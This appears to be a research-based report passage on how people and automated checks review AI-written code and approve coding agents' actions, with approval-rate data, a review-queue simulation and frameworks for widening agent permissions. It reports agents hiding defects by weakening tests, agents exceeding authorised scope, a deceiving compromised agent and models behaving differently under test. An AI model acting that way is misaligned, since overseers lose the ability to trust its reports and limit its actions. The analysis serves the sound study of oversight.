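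In its 2025 survey of about 5,000 people, DORA found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, unlike the year before, but still with lower stability. It described AI as an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Agents have improved since then, so the survey can't show whether AI adoption is still associated with lower stability.

These surveys have the same weaknesses as the ones on approval boards. They also group tools that suggest a few lines of code together with agents that can act on a live system. Better tools, more practice or a different mix of respondents could each explain why the throughput result reversed.

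### A simulation of the review queue

Alenezi's *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) distinguishes AI-written code from agents that test, repair and release it. The study is a computer simulation, so its results follow from its assumptions, not from observations of real teams.

The simulated team has eight developers, who start a new change as soon as they finish the last one. Finished changes join a queue for review, go through automated tests and then wait for the next scheduled release. The weaker version of the team has two reviewers, poorer tests and a release every 16 working hours. The stronger version has four reviewers, better tests, smaller changes and a release every two hours.

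Alenezi assumes that AI cuts the time needed to write a change by 40%. For the weaker team, Alenezi also assumes that AI-written changes are 50% larger than human-written ones, have 35% more defects per line, and take 30% longer to review than human-written changes of the same size. Nobody has measured any of these values directly in a delivery process, and some are informed guesses based on related studies.

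The weaker team's queue follows from simple arithmetic. Without AI, a change takes 12 hours to write and about 1.1 hours to review, so eight developers finish 0.67 changes an hour (8 ÷ 12) and create about 0.7 hours of review work. Two reviewers can easily keep up. The table shows how that changes as AI writes more of the code. The last column assumes that every change needs two reviews and that the second takes as long as the first:

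| Changes written by AI | Changes finished per hour | Review time per change | Reviewers' time needed | Reviewers' time needed with two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.1 hours | 36% | 73% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.7 hours | 80% | 161% |
| All | 1.11 | 1.9 hours | 105% | 210% |

Above 100%, work arrives faster than reviewers can finish it, so the queue keeps growing. In the simulation, the average wait for review rose from 2.8 to 72 working hours as the weaker team reached that point, and the typical lead time reached 82 hours, or about two working weeks. A team that has enough reviewer time for a second review when people write the code may therefore not have enough when AI writes most of it.

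Reviewers also catch a smaller share of defects in AI-written changes. In the weaker team, a 100-line change written by a person contains 0.3 defects on average, and the reviewer catches 35% of them, leaving about 0.2. The same change written by AI has 150 lines and about 0.6 defects. The reviewer catches only 23% of those, because the change is longer and AI-written code tends to look clean, so nearly 0.5 defects remain for the tests to find.

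Alenezi's simulation shows how queues form, but it assumes that reviewers are equally careful however long the queue is. Real reviewers with hundreds of changes waiting might start to skim, or approve without reading, so the simulation may understate how shallow reviews become.

With AI writing 75% of the changes and no agents in the rest of the pipeline, the two teams fared as follows:

| | Weaker team | Stronger team |
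|---|---|---|
| Lead time (working hours) | 15.7 → 17.4 | 5.6 → 4.9 |
| Change failure rate | 23.5% → 31.4% | 1.8% → 3.2% |
| Failed deployments per week | 0.85 → 1.64 | 0.31 → 0.63 |
| Restore time (working hours) | 8.9 → 12.9 | 2.3 → 2.8 |

The stronger team had reviewers to spare, so its changes went out faster, but its failed deployments also doubled. The largest single reason the failure rate rose in both teams was that each release contained more changes. This is the batch-size problem that approval boards can create, although no board caused it here.

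The weaker team also deployed 44% more often, which a manager might take for progress. All the extra deployments were unplanned repairs.

In Alenezi's model, adding reviewers shortened the wait but did almost nothing to reduce failures, while smaller changes and better tests did reduce them. This is partly because the model uses extra reviewers to shorten the queue, not to review each change a second time. Under the same assumptions, an independent second reviewer would catch about 23% of the defects that the first one missed in a 150-line AI-written change, and a second reviewer who shared the first one's mistaken belief would catch fewer.

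The assumption of an unlimited supply of work also affects the results. When Alenezi kept the number of changes fixed, so that AI only made each one quicker to write, the weaker team's lead time no longer rose, but its failure rate still rose by 6.1 percentage points. Failure rates also rose in about 97% of 600 trials that varied the AI assumptions. But those trials can't correct for the model's omission of canary releases and dependencies between services, both of which matter a great deal at Amazon.

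Alenezi's results for agents bear more directly on permissions. Agents that tested, repaired and released code shortened lead times and sped up recovery in both teams. But Alenezi assumed that an agent asked to fix a failing test would hide the defect 15% of the time, for example by weakening the test. In the stronger team, defects reaching production rose from 0.026 to 0.036 per change, because its good tests gave agents more failures to hide. When agents hid defects at least 20% of the time, they almost never lowered that team's failure rate. Alenezi recommends that agents not alter or disable tests without a person's approval.

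### Scarce reviewers in practice

Real teams show signs of the same strain. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting for review, and that AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer. The research firm DX found that the median size of a proposed change had grown by 64% across the companies it studied.

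Houck also cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review. For eight developers working 40 hours a week, that is about 22 hours combined. Alenezi's weaker team needs about 29 hours of review a week without AI and about 84 if AI writes everything.

Reviewers still find things to fix in agents' work. Alenezi cites a study of 567 changes that developers produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Projects accepted 84% of the changes, but people revised 45% of the accepted ones before acceptance. Some of those revisions probably concerned style, so the 45% figure doesn't show how many faults reviewers caught.

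Some engineers want to rely less on line-by-line code review. Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at AWS, told SE Radio (2026) that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to design, testing and validation. He recommends writing an explicit specification and generating automated tests from it.

Anthropic's Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of reversed changes or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval depending on risk. Meta's RADAR system follows a similar principle. A team that uses incidents as the limit may remove the review that would have caught a rare disaster, because that risk won't show up in the incident count until the disaster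 happens.

### Added process or a missing reviewer

One can read Amazon's response as what DORA warns against. After a run of failures, the company reportedly added a second review, more documentation and perhaps senior sign-off, just as AI was producing more changes to review. If reviewers couldn't keep up, changes would pile up and go out in larger batches. Senior sign-off would be especially slow, because there are fewer senior engineers. If, as Amazon says, AI-written code caused none of the March outages, a rule on AI-assisted changes would also have addressed the wrong problem.

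On the other reading, Amazon was restoring a control it should always have had. DORA recommends that a teammate approve every change, and the engineers who used Kiro had no such reviewer. DORA's finding about delay concerns approval from outside the team, so it doesn't apply to review by a teammate, even a senior one.

The second reading fits the December incident better. Amazon already required peer review for ordinary changes, but a misconfigured role let an agent bypass it. Requiring a reviewer closed that gap, although correcting the role was probably more important.

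The March rules are harder to judge. Two reviews by teammates would be twice as much peer review, while sign-off by a senior engineer from another team would be external approval. Amazon limited the rules to about 335 important systems and to 90 days, so they are milder than a board that reviews every change. *Accelerate* found no significant link between delivery performance and requiring external approval only for high-risk changes. But that survey predates AI agents, and a team whose AI tools have doubled its output may have much less reviewer time to spare.

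If Amazon is right that its systems let one mistake spread too far, narrower access and smaller release stages would limit the damage from the next one, even if two reviewers had approved it.

### After the 90 days

The 90 days would have ended around June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have said whether it kept the rules, or to have published incident figures from before and after they took effect. In July its technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that reviewing code was more important than ever, because a company can't excuse itself to a regulator by blaming AI.

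Amazon kept using AI in its engineering work. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline that puts the outcome of engineers' work ahead of the tools they use. The following month, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) described how thousands of agents had written every line of a new AWS product. The product runs locally on a developer's machine, so a fault in it is less likely to stop shoppers from checking out.

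Even a fall in incidents after March would be weak evidence for the rules. Amazon introduced them after an exceptionally bad week, and incidents usually fall after such a week whatever a company does. Alenezi estimates that researchers would need to follow about 50 teams for a year, with some left unchanged for comparison, to detect a change of four percentage points in the failure rate. Amazon had enough systems for such a study and could have applied the second review to a random half of the 335, then compared incidents and waiting times between the halves.

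## Approval prompts in coding agents

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally worked in much the same way. The companies can count how often users approve these requests. Researchers can also insert a harmful request among genuine ones to see whether users notice it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a change approval board.

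### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Both figures describe real use of the product, but neither article gives the number of prompts or the period, so the fall in refusals from 7% to 3% may reflect different users or different requests.

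Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. The contrast with approval prompts doesn't prove that people read the prompts carelessly, because a user can reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach, but rarely has a similar reason to refuse a request to run tests.

An approval rate alone can't establish whether reviewers check requests carefully, as the boards in the FCA's review showed. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. OpenAI has replaced most of Codex's prompts with an automated reviewer, which approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). That is a higher rate than Claude Code's users have, so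 judged by approval rate alone, the software would look less careful than they do.

Better evidence of fatigue comes from what people do to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

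*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. Because the sample contains only cases of damage, it can't show how often prompts prevented damage.

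### How often people notice a harmful request

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

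About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or not understood the command. They also had less to lose than usual, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code.

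Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes, but testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

People do better when harmful requests are common and reviewing is their only task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some requests were dangerous only because of earlier steps. Emailing a file to an approved auditor looks harmless, for example, unless the reviewer knows that the file contains data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

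| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

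Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts, and with just 20 people per display, the difference it made could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let a quarter of unsafe requests through and took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Reviewing 720 requests, the number OpenAI's users would have faced in a sample of 10,000 agent actions, would take 6.6 hours instead of 3.3.

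Automated approvers also prevent more harm when they can see a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm when the approver read only text, compared with 19.7% with no approval. The rate fell to 6.7% when the approver had a report of what the command would do.

The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they read an ordinary list of an agent's steps. A redesigned, clearer display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

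People outside the software industry also approve agent actions that go beyond the assigned task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions exceeded the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Some of these actions may have seemed welcome, since 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%, and the approved actions included reading private messages and posting the user's travel plans publicly.

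*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. They were using the agent for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, not answering approval prompts, so the result is evidence that people's general suspicion is weak, not evidence of how well prompts work.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This leaves a gap in the protection that DORA expects from peer review, because a colleague who reads the finished code can't see that the agent deleted a database or read a password while writing it.

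### Experience, auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interactive Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and come from before the automated check became the default.

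Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Someone who reached 750 sessions within those five months averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who approve each action can also refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt.

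More interruptions don't necessarily mean more prevented harm. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for outside developers are irreversible, which would be 800 in every 100,000.

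### How an automated check replaces most prompts

Claude Code's auto mode decides most approval requests for the user. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead without review. For riskier ones, such as running commands or using outside services, a language model compares the proposed action with the user's messages. The model isn't given the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway the decision. A fast first check is biased towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

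Auto mode's check is meant to stop actions that destroy data, weaken security or skip safeguards on shared systems, unless the user has clearly authorised them. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't count as permission for a mass deletion. In one case at Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user authorises it, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

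When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. When an action would go outside it, a separate AI agent considers what the user wanted, the security rules and the likely damage. OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its internal use:

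| Stage | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

People now face three prompts, instead of the 720 they would have faced under manual approval. In 93% of cases, no decision was needed because the sandbox already limited what the agent could reach.

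Cursor's coding tool has a similar check, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% for OpenAI's. Each company sends a different selection of actions for review, so the difference doesn't show that Cursor's check is stricter. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of Cursor chats with the check turned on.

### Errors in 100,000 actions

Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions.

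Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. At those rates, auto mode would miss 17 harmful actions and block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones (0.004 × 99,900). The table adds the results for auto mode's fast first pass alone and for Codex's reviewer:

| | Harmful actions missed, out of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first pass only | about 7 | about 8,500 |
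| Claude Code, both passes | 17 | about 400 |
| Codex | about 10 | about 64 |

Anthropic's slower pass lets ten more harmful actions through but raises about 8,100 fewer false alarms. In the Codex row, 7,200 of the 100,000 actions are assumed to leave the sandbox, including all the harmful ones. The row uses OpenAI's 90.3% detection rate on artificial cases, and the 0.9% of real requests that the reviewer denied are assumed to be harmless. The companies used different test cases, so the table doesn't show which product is safer.

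Only about one in six of auto mode's blocks (83 of 483) would concern a harmful action. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false alarm. The 483 blocked actions would also be a much better list for a person to review than the original 100,000, where one action in 1,000 was harmful, though the list would leave out the 17 harmful actions that auto mode missed.

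The 17% miss rate is uncertain. Auto mode missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, which is compatible with a long-run rate from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also found these actions because an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

People who performed like the testers would miss 86 of the 100. Their test used different commands, on which auto mode missed 11%, but the gap is large either way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review few enough requests to read each one properly, a situation the experiment didn't test.

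Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the most dangerous work, which alone could produce such a gap.

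### Requests with unstated limits

These checks do much worse when the user's request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared system. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. This is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

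Later versions had the same problem. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). The three agents' permission checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and stronger models didn't reliably help.

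The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that the action broke. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it. Human reviewers who didn't know the rule could easily have approved it too. The reviewer at the hypothetical bank might similarly not know the database's connection limit.

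Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch:

| | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote those limits from the benchmark's answer key, so real instructions will seldom be as complete. Still, one sentence about scope prevented more forbidden proposals than a better model did, and the user has to write it only once.

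### From single actions to standing permissions

Fatigue from answering 50 prompts in an afternoon is weak evidence of how carefully a manager would consider one request a month to widen an agent's permissions. Users often reject plans, which suggests that people engage more with broader, less frequent decisions, though a plan still covers only one task.

The consequences of a standing permission are likely to be even harder to foresee, because the person granting it doesn't have a specific file and recipient to consider, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did.

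People seem reluctant to grant standing permissions on a form. Yan had 35 participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only ten. This group blocked about 40% of excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve each action. But the standing permissions weren't the main reason. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people judge the standing permissions they grant.

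Many Claude Code users have widened the agent's permissions with much less formality. By June 2026, 62% had either switched off prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Clicking "don't ask again" turns approval of one action into a standing permission, at a time when the user mainly wants to get on with the task.

A long run of approvals is not, on its own, a good reason to stop asking for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. If reviewers refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, an unbroken record of approvals is also poor evidence that the agent never proposed a dangerous command. Meta's rule for its runbooks is sounder because it also counts reversed changes and production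 incidents.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for limits on agents' reach, ways to see their actions, or ways to undo their mistakes.

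## Human sign-off before an agent's permissions are widened

An online shop's AI agent can pay refunds of up to £50 without asking anyone. The agent's owner, the head of customer service, proposes raising the limit to £500. If the shop agrees, the agent will no longer ask for approval of refunds between £50 and £500, so whoever approves the new limit has to judge all of them in advance.

Three recent proposals set out who should approve such decisions and on what evidence. None includes data on whether approval prevents harm, and the refund case exposes gaps in all three.

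### Promotion gates in the Agentic Trust Framework

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes four levels of autonomy, named after job titles. An Intern only reads and reports. A Junior recommends actions, and a person approves each one. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal works on its own within one field and passes on only unusual cases. The alliance is a non-profit, but MassiveScale.AI, the company that hosts the specification, offers training and certification in it.

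To move up a level, an agent must pass five gates: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off. It must have had no critical incidents at its current level. The other main requirements rise with each level:

| Promotion to | Time at the previous level | Accuracy | Security tests | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | None set | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Technical owner and business owner |
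| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus a penetration test (an attempted break-in) | The same, plus the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus adversarial testing | The same, plus a risk committee |

A committee therefore signs off only on the highest level. For the other levels, the framework relies mainly on people who know the agent or its work.

The accuracy requirement is weak. The Cloud Security Alliance's description of the Junior level measures performance by how often people accept the agent's recommendations, and requires a rate above 95%. A high rate may only mean that supervisors have stopped reading the recommendations, as with approval prompts in coding agents.

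The alliance's example has the same problem. A healthcare IT team kept an agent at Intern level for two weeks and then let it recommend fixes. People approved more than 95% of the recommendations without changing them, and the alliance presents this as earned trust. The team also measured incident rates, which would be better evidence, but the alliance doesn't report them.

The alliance's description sets no expiry date for promotions, but a Principal needs continuous validation and is demoted automatically after any significant incident. The full specification also resets an agent's evaluation when the underlying model changes, according to *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article by the compliance software company RuleMesh.

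The framework may not cover the £500 request. It lists automated refunds "within limits" as a typical job for a Senior agent. The shop's agent already does that job, and would still be a Senior agent if its limit were ten times higher. The gates apply to moves between levels, and the alliance doesn't specify who may raise a limit within a level.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) closes this gap by requiring a promotion test for any change that lets the agent do even one consequential thing it couldn't do before. Permission to issue a £51 refund could therefore trigger the test. Evidence doesn't count if it has expired or doesn't apply to the new permission. For instance, a trading agent's good record on small trades doesn't qualify it to borrow money or transfer funds.

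Companies have begun to use the Agentic Trust Framework, but the evidence so far covers only whether its requirements are met on paper. In its *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), Microsoft judged that its own toolkit for governing agents fully met 18 of the framework's 25 requirements and partly met the other seven. The assessment doesn't cover how any promoted agent behaved.

### Autonomy certificates from an outside body

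Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that someone outside the company make part of the decision. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it. An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, instructions, tools and operating environment.

To get a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company runs its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

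Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below the required rate, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, and then with users who give progressively more help. Its level depends on the least help it needs to reach the required rate. Suppose that rate is 95%, and the agent decides 90% of refunds correctly alone and 96% when a user can reject its decisions. It would belong at the level where the user is an approver.

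This test measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit how much freedom it has. An agent that can do a job alone may still be safer if it has to ask a person first. The success rate also counts a wrong £5 refund the same as a wrong £500 one.

Certificates have no fixed expiry date, but a new tool or setting can invalidate one. The developer then has to apply again, though a minor update may get a faster review. A company that replaced the model behind its agent would therefore have to reapply. A new kind of refund fraud might not trigger a new review, because the agent and its software would be unchanged.

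The certificate wouldn't settle whether the shop should raise the agent's refund limit. The agent's level would stay the same, because it already pays refunds without asking and would continue to do so. The higher limit might count as a change to the agent's tools and require a renewal, but the new certificate would probably be much the same as the old one. An outside tester also can't decide how much money the shop should be willing to lose.

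Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human approval may add little protection, since an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. They leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping, and how to detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades inattentive users to approve riskier actions.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched its guidance on AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, the country's regulator for media and communications technology, took account of comments from more than 60 companies in the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance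 Framework For Agentic AI*).

IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit the data they can access. Product teams then build, test and gradually release the agents. The tests should cover whether an agent completes its tasks, follows company policy, uses its tools correctly and handles unusual cases.

IMDA also recommends that nobody give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the head of customer service may approve refunds only up to £250, somebody more senior has to sign off on a £500 limit for the agent. With this rule, an organisation can identify an approver without setting up a committee.

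When a company later alters an agent, small edits to its instructions can get a light review, while "autonomy adjustments" may need a full governance review. IMDA doesn't specify whether a higher payment limit counts as such an adjustment. A higher limit should count, because refunds that people now check would no longer need their approval.

Singapore's framework is the only one of the three that recommends limiting how long authorisations last, generally to a set time or a single session. The companies in its case studies apply this in different ways. At Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues a new authorisation for each monthly payroll. Each authorisation caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

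Tencent's coding agent asks again in each session before it edits files, but a user's approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Shell commands can also change or delete files, so the permanent approval covers a type of action at least as dangerous as editing. Tencent reduces the risk by monitoring for suspicious commands and requiring fresh approval for them.

### What carries over from software changes

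People far from the work know little about a permission, just as they know little about a code change. A committee would probably see a summary such as "300 refunds, no serious errors". It would have to think to ask how many of those refunds were close to £50, or whether staff follow different rules for expensive goods. TSB's directors relied on similar assurances when they made their decision.

A teammate may know most of what matters about a code change, but the knowledge needed to judge a permission is more likely to be spread across departments, so being close to the agent isn't enough. The head of customer service understands refunds but may know little about how language models fail. The fraud team knows how people cheat the shop, and finance knows how long a wrong payment can go unnoticed.

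DORA's warning against treating all changes alike largely applies to an agent's permissions too. A request to let the agent read delivery times needs less scrutiny than a request to let it spend money. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. The drug company MSD similarly gives agents with little autonomy a light review and the most autonomous ones more demanding reviews and tests.

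Slow approval probably also leads to large requests. If the committee meets once a month, the head of customer service has a reason to ask for £500 when £100 would do for now. The same request might include the right to issue vouchers and to change customers' bank details.

A bundle of permissions can be more dangerous than any one of them alone. An agent that can both change bank details and pay £500 refunds could send money to a thief more easily than an agent with only one of those permissions. If something goes wrong, the shop will also find it harder to tell which permission to withdraw. This is an inference from software releases, since nobody appears to have measured the effect for agents.

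### What may not carry over

Delay matters less when decisions are rare. Suppose staff handle 40 refunds between £50 and £500 each working day and spend five minutes on each. During a wait of ten working days for approval, they would spend about 33 hours on these refunds, which would cost about £670 at £20 an hour. The shop could lose more than that on two wrong refunds.

Some companies will get frequent requests to widen permissions, though. A company with 500 agents that each need a new permission every two months would have 250 requests a month, or about 12 every working day. Giving agents narrow permissions, as security experts recommend, increases the number of requests. A company can therefore end up with the same queues and tired reviewers that approval boards have.

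A new permission also remains in force until someone revokes it. Faulty code also stays in place until someone removes it, but heavy use often reveals the fault quickly. An agent may not misuse a permission until an unusual request arrives months later. By then, the company may have replaced the model behind the agent, so an approval given for one model would apply to another.

Some harm is irreversible or takes a long time to show. The shop can restore the £50 limit in seconds, but that doesn't recover money already paid out. A canary release helps only if the harm appears while somebody is watching. Customers wrongly refused a refund will complain, but those who receive £400 they weren't owed usually won't, so complaints would miss the most expensive mistakes. Finance might find these only when it checks the month's accounts.

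An agent may also act more carefully in a test than in live use, because a language model can sometimes notice signs that its surroundings are artificial. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* treats results from a test environment as specific to that environment, so a company has to justify applying them elsewhere.

Judging the agent by its record with real refunds avoids artificial tests, but the higher limit may change how customers behave. Someone who wouldn't bother to trick the agent out of £50 might try for £500. Raising the limit could therefore raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same.

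*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) recommends giving each permission a fixed ceiling that no later evidence can raise, because evidence can be wrong or manipulated. The agent can then do no more harm than the ceiling allows, even if its whole record is misleading. If good behaviour could raise the ceiling step by step, an agent or an attacker could behave well until the ceiling was high enough to exploit. An expiry date doesn't fully solve this, because the same behaviour can earn the permission again.

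### What 300 clean refunds can prove

Suppose the agent has completed 300 independent refund tasks without a serious error, which here means paying the full limit to somebody who was owed nothing. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of clean tasks. The table shows what the agent could lose at that error rate:

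| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound | Errors in 10,000 tasks | Loss at £50 per error | Loss at £500 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 33 | about £1,700 | about £17,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | £500 | £5,000 |

These are upper bounds, and the agent's real error rate might be close to zero. But if the shop accepted a possible loss of £5,000 at the old limit and wants the same at the new one, it needs a bound of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean tasks instead of 300. A single serious error would raise the number of tasks needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to about 470.

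The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If all 300 refunds were for the same faulty kettle, the agent has shown little beyond an ability to handle refunds for that kettle. The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every serious error. If it notices only half, 300 apparently clean tasks support a bound of about 2%.

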